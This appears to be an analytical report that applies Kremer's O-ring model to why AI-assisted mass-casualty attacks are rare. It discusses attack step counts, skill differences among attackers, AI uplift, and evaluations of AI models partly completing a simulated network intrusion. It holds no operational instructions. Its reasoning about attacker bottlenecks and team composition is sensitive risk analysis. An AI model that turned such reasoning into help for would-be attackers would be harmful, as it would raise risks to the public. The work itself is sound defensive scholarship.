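# Kremer's O-ring model and the rarity of catastrophic AI-enabled misuse

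## The question and Kremer's model

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to help cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. Attacks that kill many people and need specialist science have always been very rare, and one common explanation is that they require many different things at once. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) gives a formula, the O-ring model, for projects with many tasks, where a mistake in any one task can ruin the whole project. Kremer, an economist, used it to study firms, wages and poor countries, but it also gives a way to ask how rare success should be when a project has many requirements, and how much that changes when an AI system helps with some of them.

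The rarity needs explaining because so many people have some of the relevant training. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a news article from February 2026. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

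A doctorate is a poor measure of who could carry out an engineered biological attack, and experts disagree widely about how many people could. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, gives two estimates of how many Americans have the means for one kind of attack. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70. Both started from a population of 100,000 or more and multiplied it by a series of fractions, and they disagreed mainly about two of them. Montague's estimate would leave little to explain about why such attacks are rare, since almost nobody could carry one out. But if Sharkey is closer to the truth, thousands of people could attempt one and don't, so a shortage of able people can't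 be the full explanation.

Lack of interest explains some of the gap. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer. Groups that do want to kill can still have reasons to avoid mass slaughter. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and that indiscriminate killing puts these at risk. The practitioners Olvera interviewed add that biological weapons are bad weapons for almost any practical aim.

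Even so, the conjunctive explanation looks strong. A requirement is conjunctive when a project needs several inputs and fails if any one is missing. A mass-casualty attack needs someone who wants to do it, knows enough, can do the practical work, can get the necessary supplies and can avoid detection until the end. A brilliant scientist with no wish to kill poses no danger of this kind, and neither does a furious man who can't do the science. The inputs may also tend not to occur together. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that ability and motive are perhaps negatively correlated, because a person able to carry out such an attack is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose.

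Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, bases his worry about AI on the same premises. If a lack of skill stops malicious people, AI that supplies the skill removes that obstacle. In his words, it would "break the correlation between ability and motive". Suppose, for illustration, that in a country of 300 million, one person in 100,000 has the motive, one in 1,000 has the ability, and the two are unrelated. Then 3,000 people have the motive, and three of them also have the ability. If everyone had the ability, all 3,000 would have both. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, makes the milder claim that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm".

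That sum treats ability as a single thing that a person either has or lacks. But according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only limit, and material and organisational barriers remain even where intent exists. If ability consists of several requirements and AI supplies only some of them, the jump from three to 3,000 does not follow. Kremer's model lets us redo the sum with each requirement treated separately.

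### The production function

The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger. It had thousands of components, and it exploded because the launch took place at a temperature that made one of them, the seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer's other examples are humbler. Garments with slight imperfections sell at half price. A company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail through bad marketing. To capture what such cases have in common he wrote down a production function, which is an equation that relates what a firm puts in to what it can expect to get out:

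E(y) = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

E(y) is expected output, k is capital, and the exponent a, between zero and one, sets how quickly extra capital raises output. There are n tasks, with one worker per task for simplicity. B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is performed perfectly. So kᵃnB is what the firm would produce if nothing went wrong, and the bracket is the share of that output it can expect to produce.

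Everything distinctive about the model is in the bracketed term. Each q measures a worker's skill or quality at one task, which Kremer defines as the expected percentage of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker performs that task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the product worthless, one who always reduces the value by 5 percent, or one who is perfect half the time and reduces the value by 10 percent the other half. Kremer's firms are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average, so they value these three workers equally.

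The two readings of q are not interchangeable for misuse. When the question is whether a catastrophe happens at all, q is most naturally read as the chance that a task succeeds outright, and the bracket becomes the chance that every task succeeds. The rest of the formula mostly drops out. An attacker has no output that grows with the size of the workforce, and capital becomes one of the required tasks, which the project fails if it lacks the money and equipment it needs.

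Three assumptions hold the bracket together, and each one fits misuse a little differently from the way it fits a firm.

Kremer assumes that different workers make mistakes independently, so success at one task does not change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing all the tasks is then the product of their separate chances. For example, if two independent tasks each have a one-half chance of success, both succeed a quarter of the time. If the people who succeed at one are always the people who succeed at the other, both succeed half the time, and if success at one rules out success at the other, they never both succeed. Independence is harder to believe when one person does every task, because that person brings the same care or carelessness to all of them.

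Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a production chain. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to one good one. This sounds right for much skilled work, but Kremer notes an exception in which two pilots in one cockpit can back each other up. If each would succeed 90 percent of the time, and they fail independently, at least one succeeds 99 percent of the time. Backups raise a task's q, so a calculation that ignores them underestimates the chance of success. The assumption also allows the whole process to be repeated, and Kremer's firms can do this as often as they like. For misuse, the equivalent is another attempt or another attacker.

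The remaining assumption is that a failed task destroys value. In the general model it may destroy only some of the value, as with the flawed garments. Kremer assumes total loss only in a variant where tasks are done in sequence and a worker at each stage either passes the product on intact or ruins it. Later mistakes then waste more, because all the earlier work is lost. Real attacks can also fail partially. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people even though its delivery fell far short of the plan. Assuming total loss is therefore reasonable for judging whether an attack reaches some catastrophic scale, but not for judging whether it hurts anyone.

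### What multiplication does to the numbers

*Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* (Collins, 2013) calculates that a firm with ten tasks and a q of 0.95 at each can expect 60 percent of full output. At 0.90 the figure is 35 percent. At 0.50 it is 0.1 percent, or about one chance in a thousand on the all-or-nothing reading. Someone who succeeds half the time at each of ten difficult tasks would strike most colleagues as fairly capable, yet the whole project would almost always fail. The model also magnifies differences between workers. A q of 0.95 is not quite twice 0.50, but over ten tasks the better team is some 600 times as productive.

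Kremer was interested in this stretching. Income per head in the United States was about twenty times that of Bangladesh at the time, even after adjustment for prices, and it was hard to believe that American workers were twenty times as skilled. Under his function they don't have to be, because small differences in skill produce large differences in output. The function also implies that skilled people end up working together, as Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie did. An improvement at one task is worth more the better the other tasks go, so the firm with the best people in every other post will bid the most for a good person to fill the last one.

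A few badly done tasks reduce output out of proportion to their number. In Collins's example, nine workers are perfect and a tenth fails half the time, which halves output. In Kremer's example, the quality of work across an economy falls by half at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output drops by 75 percent, because a half times a half is a quarter. Kremer adds that the reward for being good at any of the other tasks also drops by 75 percent, so people have less reason to get good at them. If would-be attackers reason the same way, expecting to fail at one task puts them off the rest of the project, and attacks would be rare partly because some people never start.

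### From firms to misuse

No published work appears to apply Kremer's model explicitly to misuse. Recent work that builds on the model is about jobs. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends it to workers who each perform two tasks, to study how automation affects pay gaps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) analyses firms that hand runs of neighbouring steps to AI. The closest work on violence is *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007), which uses biographies of 148 Palestinian suicide bombers and finds that the older and better educated among them went to more important targets and were less likely to fail or be caught. This matching closely resembles the one Kremer derives, but the paper's theory comes from Gary Becker's economics of crime and concerns one person's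 ability rather than a long chain of tasks. Applying the O-ring model to AI misuse is therefore an inference, and its validity depends on how well the model's assumptions fit.

Risk analysts often use the same multiplication under other names. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the expected harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. For an attack with several phases, the chance of success is the product of the chances of success in each phase. They call this an AND-gate model, after the electronic component that gives a signal only when all its inputs are on. When either of two routes is enough, they use an OR-gate, which involves the same calculation as the example of the two pilots.

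Their product differs from Kremer's in that each phase's chance of success is conditional on every earlier phase having succeeded. A product of conditional chances is exact whether or not the tasks are independent. But the chances are harder to estimate, because an analyst must judge how likely the sort of actor who has already got that far is to succeed at the next task. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they do not vary the chances by type of actor and that they neglect correlation between stages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a similar design, in which each step depends only on whether the previous step succeeded or failed. The paper acknowledges that its model cannot represent a step that partly succeeds and so makes a later one harder.

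In this report, an actor is a person, group or state that might attempt a harmful project, and the bottleneck is the task with the lowest chance of success. A project can't succeed more often than its bottleneck does, even if the tasks aren't independent. If they are independent, and nine have a 0.99 chance of success and one has a 0.10 chance, the project has about a 9 percent chance. Perfecting the nine would raise that only to 10 percent.

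Uplift is the improvement AI gives a person over what that person could do with other tools, usually the internet. It can be absolute or relative, and the two are easy to confuse. If 1 percent of novices finish a task with the internet and 2 percent finish it with AI, their chance of success has doubled, but only one more novice in a hundred finishes. If AI raises experts' success rate from 60 to 70 percent, their relative gain is smaller than the novices', but their absolute gain is ten times as large.

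Prevalence is the number of harmful projects that succeed in a given period, which equals the number attempted times their average chance of success. A thousand attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, produce one success on average. Kremer's formula gives at most the average chance of success, and a low chance does not make successes rare if there are enough attempts. Amodei relies on this point in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He would bet against attacks happening the instant they become widely possible, but he fears what small chances add up to over millions of people and several years. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) includes the number of attempts in its estimate. It starts with the number of people at each level of training, then multiplies by the share who are technically able, the share whom nobody would stop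 and the share who would try in a given year.

The model might help answer three separate questions about misuse: how many steps a catastrophic project has, why success is so rare, and why actors differ so widely in their chances. Answering one does not settle the others. The formula probably cannot be used to find the number of steps, because Kremer's n is an input, and he allows that a waiter's job can count as one task or as three. Multiplication can produce both the rarity and the wide differences, as the ten-task calculations show, but so can a shortage of people who want to try.

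The effect of AI is the hardest of the three, because it may help with some tasks and some actors much more than others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors would gain mainly information and troubleshooting, but the need for expertise and physical work would still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure, so they can turn better information into capacity. States start from a high level and may gain less in relative terms, but a modest improvement could matter more for them because they already have the specialists and laboratories to use it.

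## Whether the model predicts the number of steps

The O-ring model can't predict how many steps a catastrophic misuse of AI would need, because the user has to supply the number of tasks, n, before the formula gives an answer. For most of his paper Kremer treats n as "technologically fixed", meaning that the technology determines it and the economist takes it as given. A wrong value of n would produce an answer that looked just as good.

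Kremer also doubts that a job has one correct number of tasks. He is willing to say that a car takes more tasks than a bicycle, because more can go wrong with a car, but he finds it harder to make what he calls cardinal statements, which give the number itself. His example is a waiter, whose work can count as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three tasks (the order, the serving and the bill) with a q of about 0.99 each. Three tasks at 0.99 multiply to about 0.97, so the restaurant loses the same share of value either way.

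Likewise, an analyst can count the planning of an attack as one task or twenty without changing the overall chance of success, as long as they adjust the q of each task to match.

### Why success rates don't reveal n

Even if we knew how often projects succeed, we couldn't work out the number of steps from that alone. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Three tasks with a q of 0.10 would produce about that rate, but so would ten tasks at 0.50, 66 at 0.90 or 135 at 0.95. The first is a project with three nearly hopeless obstacles, and the last is a very long string of routine jobs. Someone trying to prevent attacks would want to know which it is.

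Success rates for several groups don't determine the number of tasks either. Suppose one group succeeds in 0.1 percent of its attempts and a better one in 35 percent. Ten tasks fit these rates if the groups have a q of 0.50 and 0.90. Five tasks fit exactly as well if we square each q, giving 0.25 and 0.81. The same squaring works for any number of groups, so adding more would never show whether there are ten tasks or five. This is because the model has no measure of skill apart from success at tasks, and the analyst decides how big a task is.

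If we knew q from some other source, we could solve for n. An actor who succeeds at a typical task 90 percent of the time, and at the whole project once in a thousand attempts, must face about 66 tasks. But the measured q depends on how the tester divides the project into tasks. Bigger tasks have a lower q, so fewer of them are needed to explain the same result. There have also been fewer than about two dozen biological attacks in history, which is too few to measure a success rate of one in a thousand.

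Records of where attempts failed would be more informative. If nine in ten attempts failed at the same point, that point would be a good candidate for the bottleneck. But investigators would still be sorting the failures into tasks they had defined themselves.

### What follows when actors choose their project

Later in the paper Kremer lets firms choose n, the number of tasks. A manufacturer can build a simple $150 video recorder or an $800 one with a timer and remote control. A farmer can scatter seeds and wait, or can build terraces, dig irrigation ditches and grow seedlings in a nursery. More tasks here means a different, more complicated project with more places where a mistake spoils the result, not the same work divided more finely. Kremer sees no reason to expect more mistakes if one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut.

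He writes B(n) for the value of output per task when every task goes perfectly. He assumes that B rises as a project becomes more complicated, at least over some range, and that each further task adds less than the one before. A firm therefore gains something from complexity and pays for it with extra chances to fail. With competition among firms, each one chooses the n at which

−log q = B′(n) / B(n)

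The left side is roughly the proportion by which one more task lowers the chance that everything goes right, which is about 5 percent when q is 0.95. The right side is the proportion by which one more task raises the value of a perfect result. A firm should keep adding tasks until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. The loss from each extra task is smaller for a more skilled firm, so more skilled firms choose projects with more tasks.

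We need to know B to calculate the number of tasks from this condition. If B grows with the square root of n, for example, producers with a q of 0.99 choose about 50 tasks, those with 0.95 choose about 10, and those with 0.90 choose about 5. If B grows with the fourth root instead, all three numbers fall by half, but their order stays the same. In the square-root case, all three producers succeed about 60 percent of the time, because the more skilled ones take on enough extra tasks to offset their advantage. An observer who saw only their success rates would therefore think they were equally skilled.

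The condition can apply to attackers even though they don't hire in a competitive labour market. It holds for anyone of fixed skill who wants to maximise the chance of success times the value of success, if B(n) is now the value that person places on a finished project with n tasks. Nobody knows B(n) for terrorists, so the model gives an ordering rather than a number of steps. Well-staffed states and organisations attempt complicated projects, and people with little skill prefer simple means. The model also implies that skilled people will choose simple means if a more elaborate attack would gain them little. Anything that raises q, including AI, should lead actors to attempt more complicated projects.

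Some evidence suggests that attackers prefer simple means. Righetti estimates that, among lone would-be bioterrorists willing to work for a month, only about a third would work for three, plausibly because easier kinds of attack are available. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gave up on biological weapons after several failures and turned to a chemical one. Both examples fit Kremer's condition, though people also abandon difficult projects simply because they are discouraged, and Righetti's estimate rests partly on judgement.

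Economists who extended Kremer's model to whole economies also got rankings. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) allows for any number of economies, activities and capabilities, and still multiplies the chances of failure together. Economies with more capability then have relatively higher output in the activities that demand more of it. Economists can use data on which economies specialise in which activities to tell higher capability from lower, but not to count the tasks in any product.

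Because attackers can choose their steps, holding n fixed while changing q can also mislead. In *Coase Meets Bellman* (2019), a theory of supply chains, producers who face a higher failure rate among their suppliers do more of the work themselves, and the price of the final good rises only moderately. An attacker may likewise redesign a project to avoid an unreliable step. A calculation that lowers the chances of success but keeps the original steps would then overstate how much harder the attack has become.

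### What analysts have counted

If n were a fact about biological attacks, careful analysts should arrive at similar numbers. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) gives different numbers in two versions from the same year. The February version has six steps, taken from an earlier "biorisk chain" by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson: forming the intent, planning, data, laboratory work, testing and release. The later version has five. Intent no longer has a step of its own, testing and data are gone, and acquisition has become a separate step. The requirements for a biological attack had not changed between the versions. The number probably changed because the later version takes its scores for each step from an OpenAI study that had set five tasks.

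Walsh acknowledges that a real scenario may not include every step, and that the quantities that determine probability and consequence are not independent. In the February version, he also gives scenarios with and without AI the same steps, because he judged that the AI tools of early 2024 could not yet reliably replace a step.

Righetti's report contains several different counts. The technical process has four stages, or five with an optional one. Righetti groups the difficulties into three barriers (scientific discovery, operational planning and laboratory skill). The risk estimate has six parameters, but they don't correspond to Walsh's six steps. Two of them, the number of people and the number of deaths, aren't chances of success. The parameter for operational success covers several jobs that another analyst might list separately. The wish to attack, which Walsh counts as a step, becomes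 the share of people who would try in a given year. Righetti also notes that a builder may have to go through the technical stages several times. This raises the waiter problem again, because a stage repeated three times could count as one task or three.

The longest of these lists of biological steps came from the US government. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, part of a 2008 review, describes a model in which every attack passes through 17 stages in a fixed order. Five are chances for the defenders to detect or stop the attack, and the other 12 are choices by the attacker, including how often to attack. The review committee added an 18th stage for the consequences, but it also recommended dropping two stages, called five others "a somewhat artificial taxonomy" and suggested that two more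 might be merged. Dropping the first two and merging each of the other groups into one stage would have reduced the original 17 stages to ten.

Step counts for computer attacks vary just as widely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* builds its nine models from a public catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. Anterola and colleagues take their evidence on AI capability from a simulated attack on a company network, and the simulation's designers divided the attack into 32 steps. These counts don't show that breaking into a network is five times as complicated as a biological attack.

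### Whether a fixed convention rescues the count

A sensible reply is that analysts could agree on one list of steps and estimate the chance of each step given success at the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of completing every step, even if the steps aren't independent. An analyst who divides the task into five steps and one who divides it into ten would get the same result if both estimated correctly. The number of steps would be an arbitrary convention, like the length of a metre, but analysts could still use it.

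This reply is partly right, because a shared list lets people see where they disagree. For example, the two estimates of how many Americans could carry out a biological attack differed mainly in two fractions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives this benefit as a reason for publishing detailed numbers, but advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

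A fixed list of steps can also show progress when no attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, and that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 three months later. Neither finished the whole attack, so their overall success rates were the same. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in two of ten runs. The improvement from 11 to 16 is informative because the list stayed the same, although completing 16 of 32 steps doesn't mean a model has overcome half the difficulty, since the last few steps could be the hardest. The effort allowed also has to stay the same. Performance rose by up to 59 percent when models could process ten times as much text, so Anterola and colleagues include a fixed budget in their proposed test.

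This reply is weak because the number of steps stops mattering only when the estimates are correct, and there is little data to correct them with. Walsh's figures illustrate this. His five-step simulation gives an average chance of success of 0.005 without AI and 0.017 with it. Five equal steps would need a q of about 0.35 without AI and 0.44 with it to give those totals. Adding a sixth step with the same q lowers the totals to about 0.002 and 0.008, and AI then multiplies the risk by more than four instead of 3.4. These changes are correct if the sixth step is a real extra requirement. But if the analyst split one of the five steps without raising the q of both halves, the attack wrongly looks less than half as likely as before. An expert who gives every step a cautious middling number will make this mistake without noticing.

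The number of steps chosen can even change which actors seem most dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models a world with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. When a biological release takes many steps, a powerful actor is the most likely source, but as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become more likely. In a simpler example, a thousand weak actors each have a q of 0.50 and ten strong ones each have a q of 0.90. With ten steps, the weak group should have about one success and the strong group three or four. With five steps, the weak group should have about 31 and the strong group about six. But if the five steps are only the original ten joined in pairs, every q has to be squared, and the strong group stays ahead. Readers of such a result need to know whether the shorter list means an easier project or just a coarser description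 of the same one.

Conditional estimates also become unmanageable as the list of steps grows. The 2006 government model used fixed stages, and the probabilities at many of them depended on what had happened earlier. For each of 28 biological agents, according to the National Academies, the model allowed up to 350 million paths and needed at least 5,448 probabilities, which experts had to estimate by judgement. The committee still saw a possible use for such fine divisions, because some may match activities that intelligence agencies can look for. An agency watching for signs of preparation therefore has more reason to want a long list than someone who only wants the total probability.

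The same review's chapter on *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* raises a more basic objection, that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with chances that did not depend on how much damage each option would do. Real attackers adapt their means to what seems likely to work. The committee proposed models in which the attacker picks the best available option after seeing the defences, and it advised against basing decisions on the 2006 assessment until the department had corrected this and other faults. We can use conditional estimates for each step on a fixed list to work out how likely one route is to succeed, but not how many people will take it or what they will do if somebody blocks it.

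Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological attacks is too thin to support a numerical risk threshold, even with the structure of the calculation settled. A convention for dividing projects into requirements is more useful for comparing them. When analysts divide two projects by the same rules, one may have three requirements that the other lacks. If the remaining requirements are equally hard, the project with the extra three is harder for any actor who might fail at one of them.

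## What multiplication implies for rarity and for differences between actors

In the O-ring model, an actor's chance of completing a project is the product of its chances of success at each step. When there are many steps, most actors have a chance close to zero and a few have a much higher chance than the rest, even if their skills differ only moderately. The model can't be used to determine how many steps a project has.

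Suppose a project has ten tasks and there are three equally common kinds of actor, whose chance q of completing each task is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Although these values are evenly spaced, the worst actor completes the project about once in 9,500 attempts, the middle actor about once in 1,000 and the best about once in 165. If each kind makes the same number of attempts, the best third achieves 85 percent of the successes. The average chance of completing the project is 2.4 times the middle actor's, because the best actors' much higher success rate pulls it up.

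Statisticians call this shape right-skewed. Kremer derives it from a symmetric distribution of skill and offers it as one reason incomes have a long upper tail, both within countries and between them. He adds that the logarithm of output will be symmetric, but this holds only if the logarithm of q is also symmetric. It roughly holds in the example, where the best actor is six times as likely to succeed as the middle one, and the middle one is nine times as likely as the worst.

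Capital widens the gaps in output further in Kremer's model. Skilled workers waste less capital, so firms give them more of it, and output then rises with q to the power n/(1 − a) instead of n, where a is the exponent on capital. With ten tasks and an a of one third, output rises with the fifteenth power of q instead of the tenth. Backers of violent groups might have a similar effect if they fund the people who seem most competent, though they may be poor judges of competence.

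### Shockley's eight hurdles

The physicist William Shockley used the same arithmetic in a 1957 paper to explain why some scientists publish so much more than others. He collected data on publications and patents from large government, industrial and university laboratories. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) reproduces a typical count of papers over four years, in which more than a third of the staff had published nothing and a very small fraction had written a large part of the total.

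The ecologist Brian McGill describes Shockley's explanation in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*. Shockley divided the writing of a paper into eight hurdles: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, having the determination to submit, and persisting with the changes a journal wants. If a person has a separate chance of clearing each hurdle, the number of papers they publish is proportional to the product of the eight chances. Someone who is 50 percent better than average at every hurdle would publish about 26 times as many papers as average, since 1.5 to the eighth power is 25.6.

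A reader of McGill's article calculated that if half of all scientists are above average at each of eight hurdles, and the abilities are unrelated, only about four in a thousand are above average at all of them.

Shockley's factor of 26 is possible only if the average scientist's chance of clearing each hurdle is well below one, because no chance can exceed one. If the average scientist already clears each hurdle 80 percent of the time, even a perfect scientist is only 25 percent better at each and publishes about six times as much. Similarly, if ordinary attackers have a q of 0.95 at ten tasks, a perfect attacker is only 1.7 times as likely to succeed, but if their q is 0.50, a perfect attacker is about 1,000 times as likely. The model therefore predicts huge differences between actors only in projects that most of them would find very hard.

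Shockley's data are consistent with his explanation but don't establish it. Three abilities that vary a lot between people can produce much the same spread as eight that vary less, so we can't infer the number of hurdles from the spread, just as we can't infer n from success rates. Readers of McGill's article also proposed the Matthew effect, in which early success brings money and collaborators, which bring more success. That could produce a similar skew without any hurdles. A violent group whose first attack succeeds may likewise find it easier to recruit and raise funds, so even if a few groups did most of the damage, that would not prove that the chance of success is a product of many chances.

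The usual curves also fit worst at the top of the distribution. Multiplying many independent factors adds their logarithms, so the product tends towards a log-normal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, compared the log-normal and Pareto distributions with extensive data on publication rates and found that both described only low and moderate success adequately. His own multi-factor theory fitted the whole range. For misuse, fitting a curve to ordinary actors and extending it to the most capable ones, who matter most, would be risky.

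### What groups gain

A group can give each task to whoever is best at it, while a lone actor has to complete them all. Suppose two people face ten tasks, and each has a q of 0.9 at the five where the other has a q of 0.5. Alone, either would complete all ten about 1.8 percent of the time. If they divide the tasks by ability, they succeed about 35 percent of the time, or 19 times as often. This is compatible with Kremer's rule that two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one, because a single skilled person still does each task.

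How people sort themselves into teams also affects the total number of successes. If two workers have a q of 0.9, two have a q of 0.5, and each project has two tasks, two mixed teams will each succeed 45 percent of the time, for an average of 0.9 successes in total. If the good workers pair up instead, they succeed 81 percent of the time and the other pair 25 percent, for an average of 1.06. The gain is larger with longer projects. A movement that concentrates its best people in one cell should therefore expect more successes than one that spreads them across several.

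But good partners are hard to find. In Kremer's model, large populations help people find partners of similar skill. He gives the example of Fred Astaire, born in Omaha, and Ginger Rogers, born in Independence, Missouri, who had to go to New York to meet. Teams also match badly when skill is hard to observe. Finding partners and judging their skill should both be harder for people planning a mass killing, because they can't recruit openly. Each new partner may also give the plan away, so a group has to keep its members from talking, which a lone actor doesn't have to do.

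### Bounds without independence

The figure of one in a thousand for ten tasks at 0.50 comes from the product rule, so it holds only if the tasks are independent. Without independence there is still a limit on each side. If P is the chance of completing every task, then

max(0, 1 − [(1 − q₁) + (1 − q₂) + … + (1 − qₙ)]) ≤ P ≤ min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

The upper limit on P is the chance of success at the bottleneck. P reaches this limit when everyone who succeeds at the hardest task also succeeds at all the others. The lower limit is 100 percent minus the sum of the chances of failure at each task. P reaches it when no attempt fails at more than one task. If the chances of failure add up to 100 percent or more, the lower limit is zero, because every attempt could fail at some task.

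For ten tasks with the same q, the possible range looks like this:

| q at each task | Lowest possible chance | Product rule | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

When tasks are hard, the product rule gives a figure close to the lowest possible value. For ten tasks that each have a 0.50 chance of success, the rule gives about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at all ten. If the tasks are not independent, the true chance can be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

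This matters for the claim that many requirements make catastrophes rare. If one task succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the project can't succeed more often than that, however easy the other tasks are. A project with ten tasks that each succeed half the time also has about a one-in-a-thousand chance under the product rule, but it stays that rare only if successes don't cluster in the same attempts. One very hard task is therefore a much more reliable explanation of rarity than many moderately hard ones.

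An actor who succeeds at one task is probably more likely to succeed at the next, because patience, money and intelligence help with most tasks. Some factors have the opposite effect, since time spent on one task is not available for another, and long preparation gives the authorities more chances to notice. The positive effect seems likely to be stronger when the actors differ widely.

### Unequal actors

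Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, all by actors with a q of 0.50 on each of ten independent tasks. About one attempt succeeds. Now suppose 100 of the attempts come from actors with a q of 0.90 and the other 900 from actors with a q of 0.456. The average q is still 0.50, but about 35 attempts succeed. The 100 attempts by the more skilled actors account for nearly all of these successes, while the other 900 produce about a third of a success on average.

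Each actor in this example satisfies the independence assumption, but pooling the actors makes the tasks dependent, because an attempt that has passed several tasks is more likely to be a skilled actor's. Half of all attempts pass the first task. By the sixth, skilled actors make 77 percent of the remaining attempts, and the chance of passing is about 0.80. By the tenth, it is 0.89. An analyst who correctly measured a success rate of 0.50 at every task across all the actors, and then multiplied those rates, would underestimate the number of successes by a factor of about 36.

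The spread of skill has this effect because people who are good at one task are also good at the others. If each actor instead had a one-in-ten chance of a q of 0.90 at each task, independently of the other tasks, and a q of 0.456 otherwise, actors would still differ, but their average chance of success would be one in a thousand, the same as when everyone had 0.50. So the number of successes depends on whether the population includes people who are strong at every task, and separate statistics on each skill can't show that.

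The average q is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts succeed. If only 10 of the 1,000 attempts came from actors with a q of 0.90, and the rest still had 0.456, the expected number of successes would fall from 35 to about four, while the average q would fall only from 0.50 to 0.46. A survey of would-be attackers could easily miss a difference that small, and the experts Olvera consulted disagreed by a factor of roughly a hundred about how many capable people there are.

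Weak actors can make up for their low chances of success if there are enough of them. In the example, it would take about 90,000 attempts at q = 0.456 to match the successes of the hundred skilled actors. Amodei argues that defending against destruction means defending against the most numerous threats, which are likely to be smaller actors. Under the O-ring model, that holds only if the ratio of weak actors to strong ones exceeds the ratio of a strong actor's chance of success to a weak one's, or if something raises the weak actors' q.

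A low chance of success per attempt keeps successes rare only if the number of attempts is also limited. The chance of at least one success can't exceed the number of attempts times the average chance per attempt, even if the attempts influence one another. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, ten attempts carry at most a 1 percent risk of at least one success, while a thousand independent attempts carry a risk of about 63 percent.

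The number of attempts can change for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Amodei points out that serial killers were very common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied more famous ones, and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s as serial killing declined. He attributes the change to imitation rather than new technology. If he is right, a well-publicised attack could lead to many more attempts even if each was as likely to fail as before, so past numbers of attempts would be a weak guide to future ones.

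### Skill and the wish to do harm

All of this assumes that skilled people attempt attacks as readily as anyone else. If skilled people are less likely to want to do mass harm, as Amodei suspects, they will make fewer attempts. In the example with 100 skilled and 900 less skilled actors, if the skilled ones were only a tenth as willing to try, they would make 10 attempts instead of 100, and the expected number of successes would fall from 35 to just under four.

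Even then, skilled actors account for nine in ten successes. The two groups would contribute equally only if skilled actors were a hundred times less willing than the others.

This makes the relation hard to study from successful attacks. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against a negative relation. Amodei replies that if an attack requires high ability, those who succeed will have high ability even if most able people have no wish to attack. The example supports this, since most successful attackers are skilled even in a population where skill strongly discourages attacks. For the same reason, the education of successful attackers can't confirm a negative relation either. Confirming one would require comparing skilled people who try, including those who fail, with skilled people who don't.

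Groups also hide the relation when they select their members. Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *The Quality of Terror*, models a government, a terrorist organisation and its potential volunteers. People with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer, but the organisation screens them for quality. The operatives researchers observe are therefore not poor or uneducated, even though a lack of economic opportunity encourages people to volunteer.

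*Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2012) provides some evidence that fits this account. It covers 157 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide attacks between 2000 and 2006. About 20 percent (31 people) had attended or were attending higher education, compared with 8 percent of the Palestinian population. Earlier research had found no direct link between economic conditions and the number of attacks, but this study found that when unemployment was high, organisations recruited attackers who were better educated, older and more experienced, and sent them to more important targets. This suggests that good jobs keep able people out of terrorism, so the shortage of skilled attackers may depend partly on the economy.

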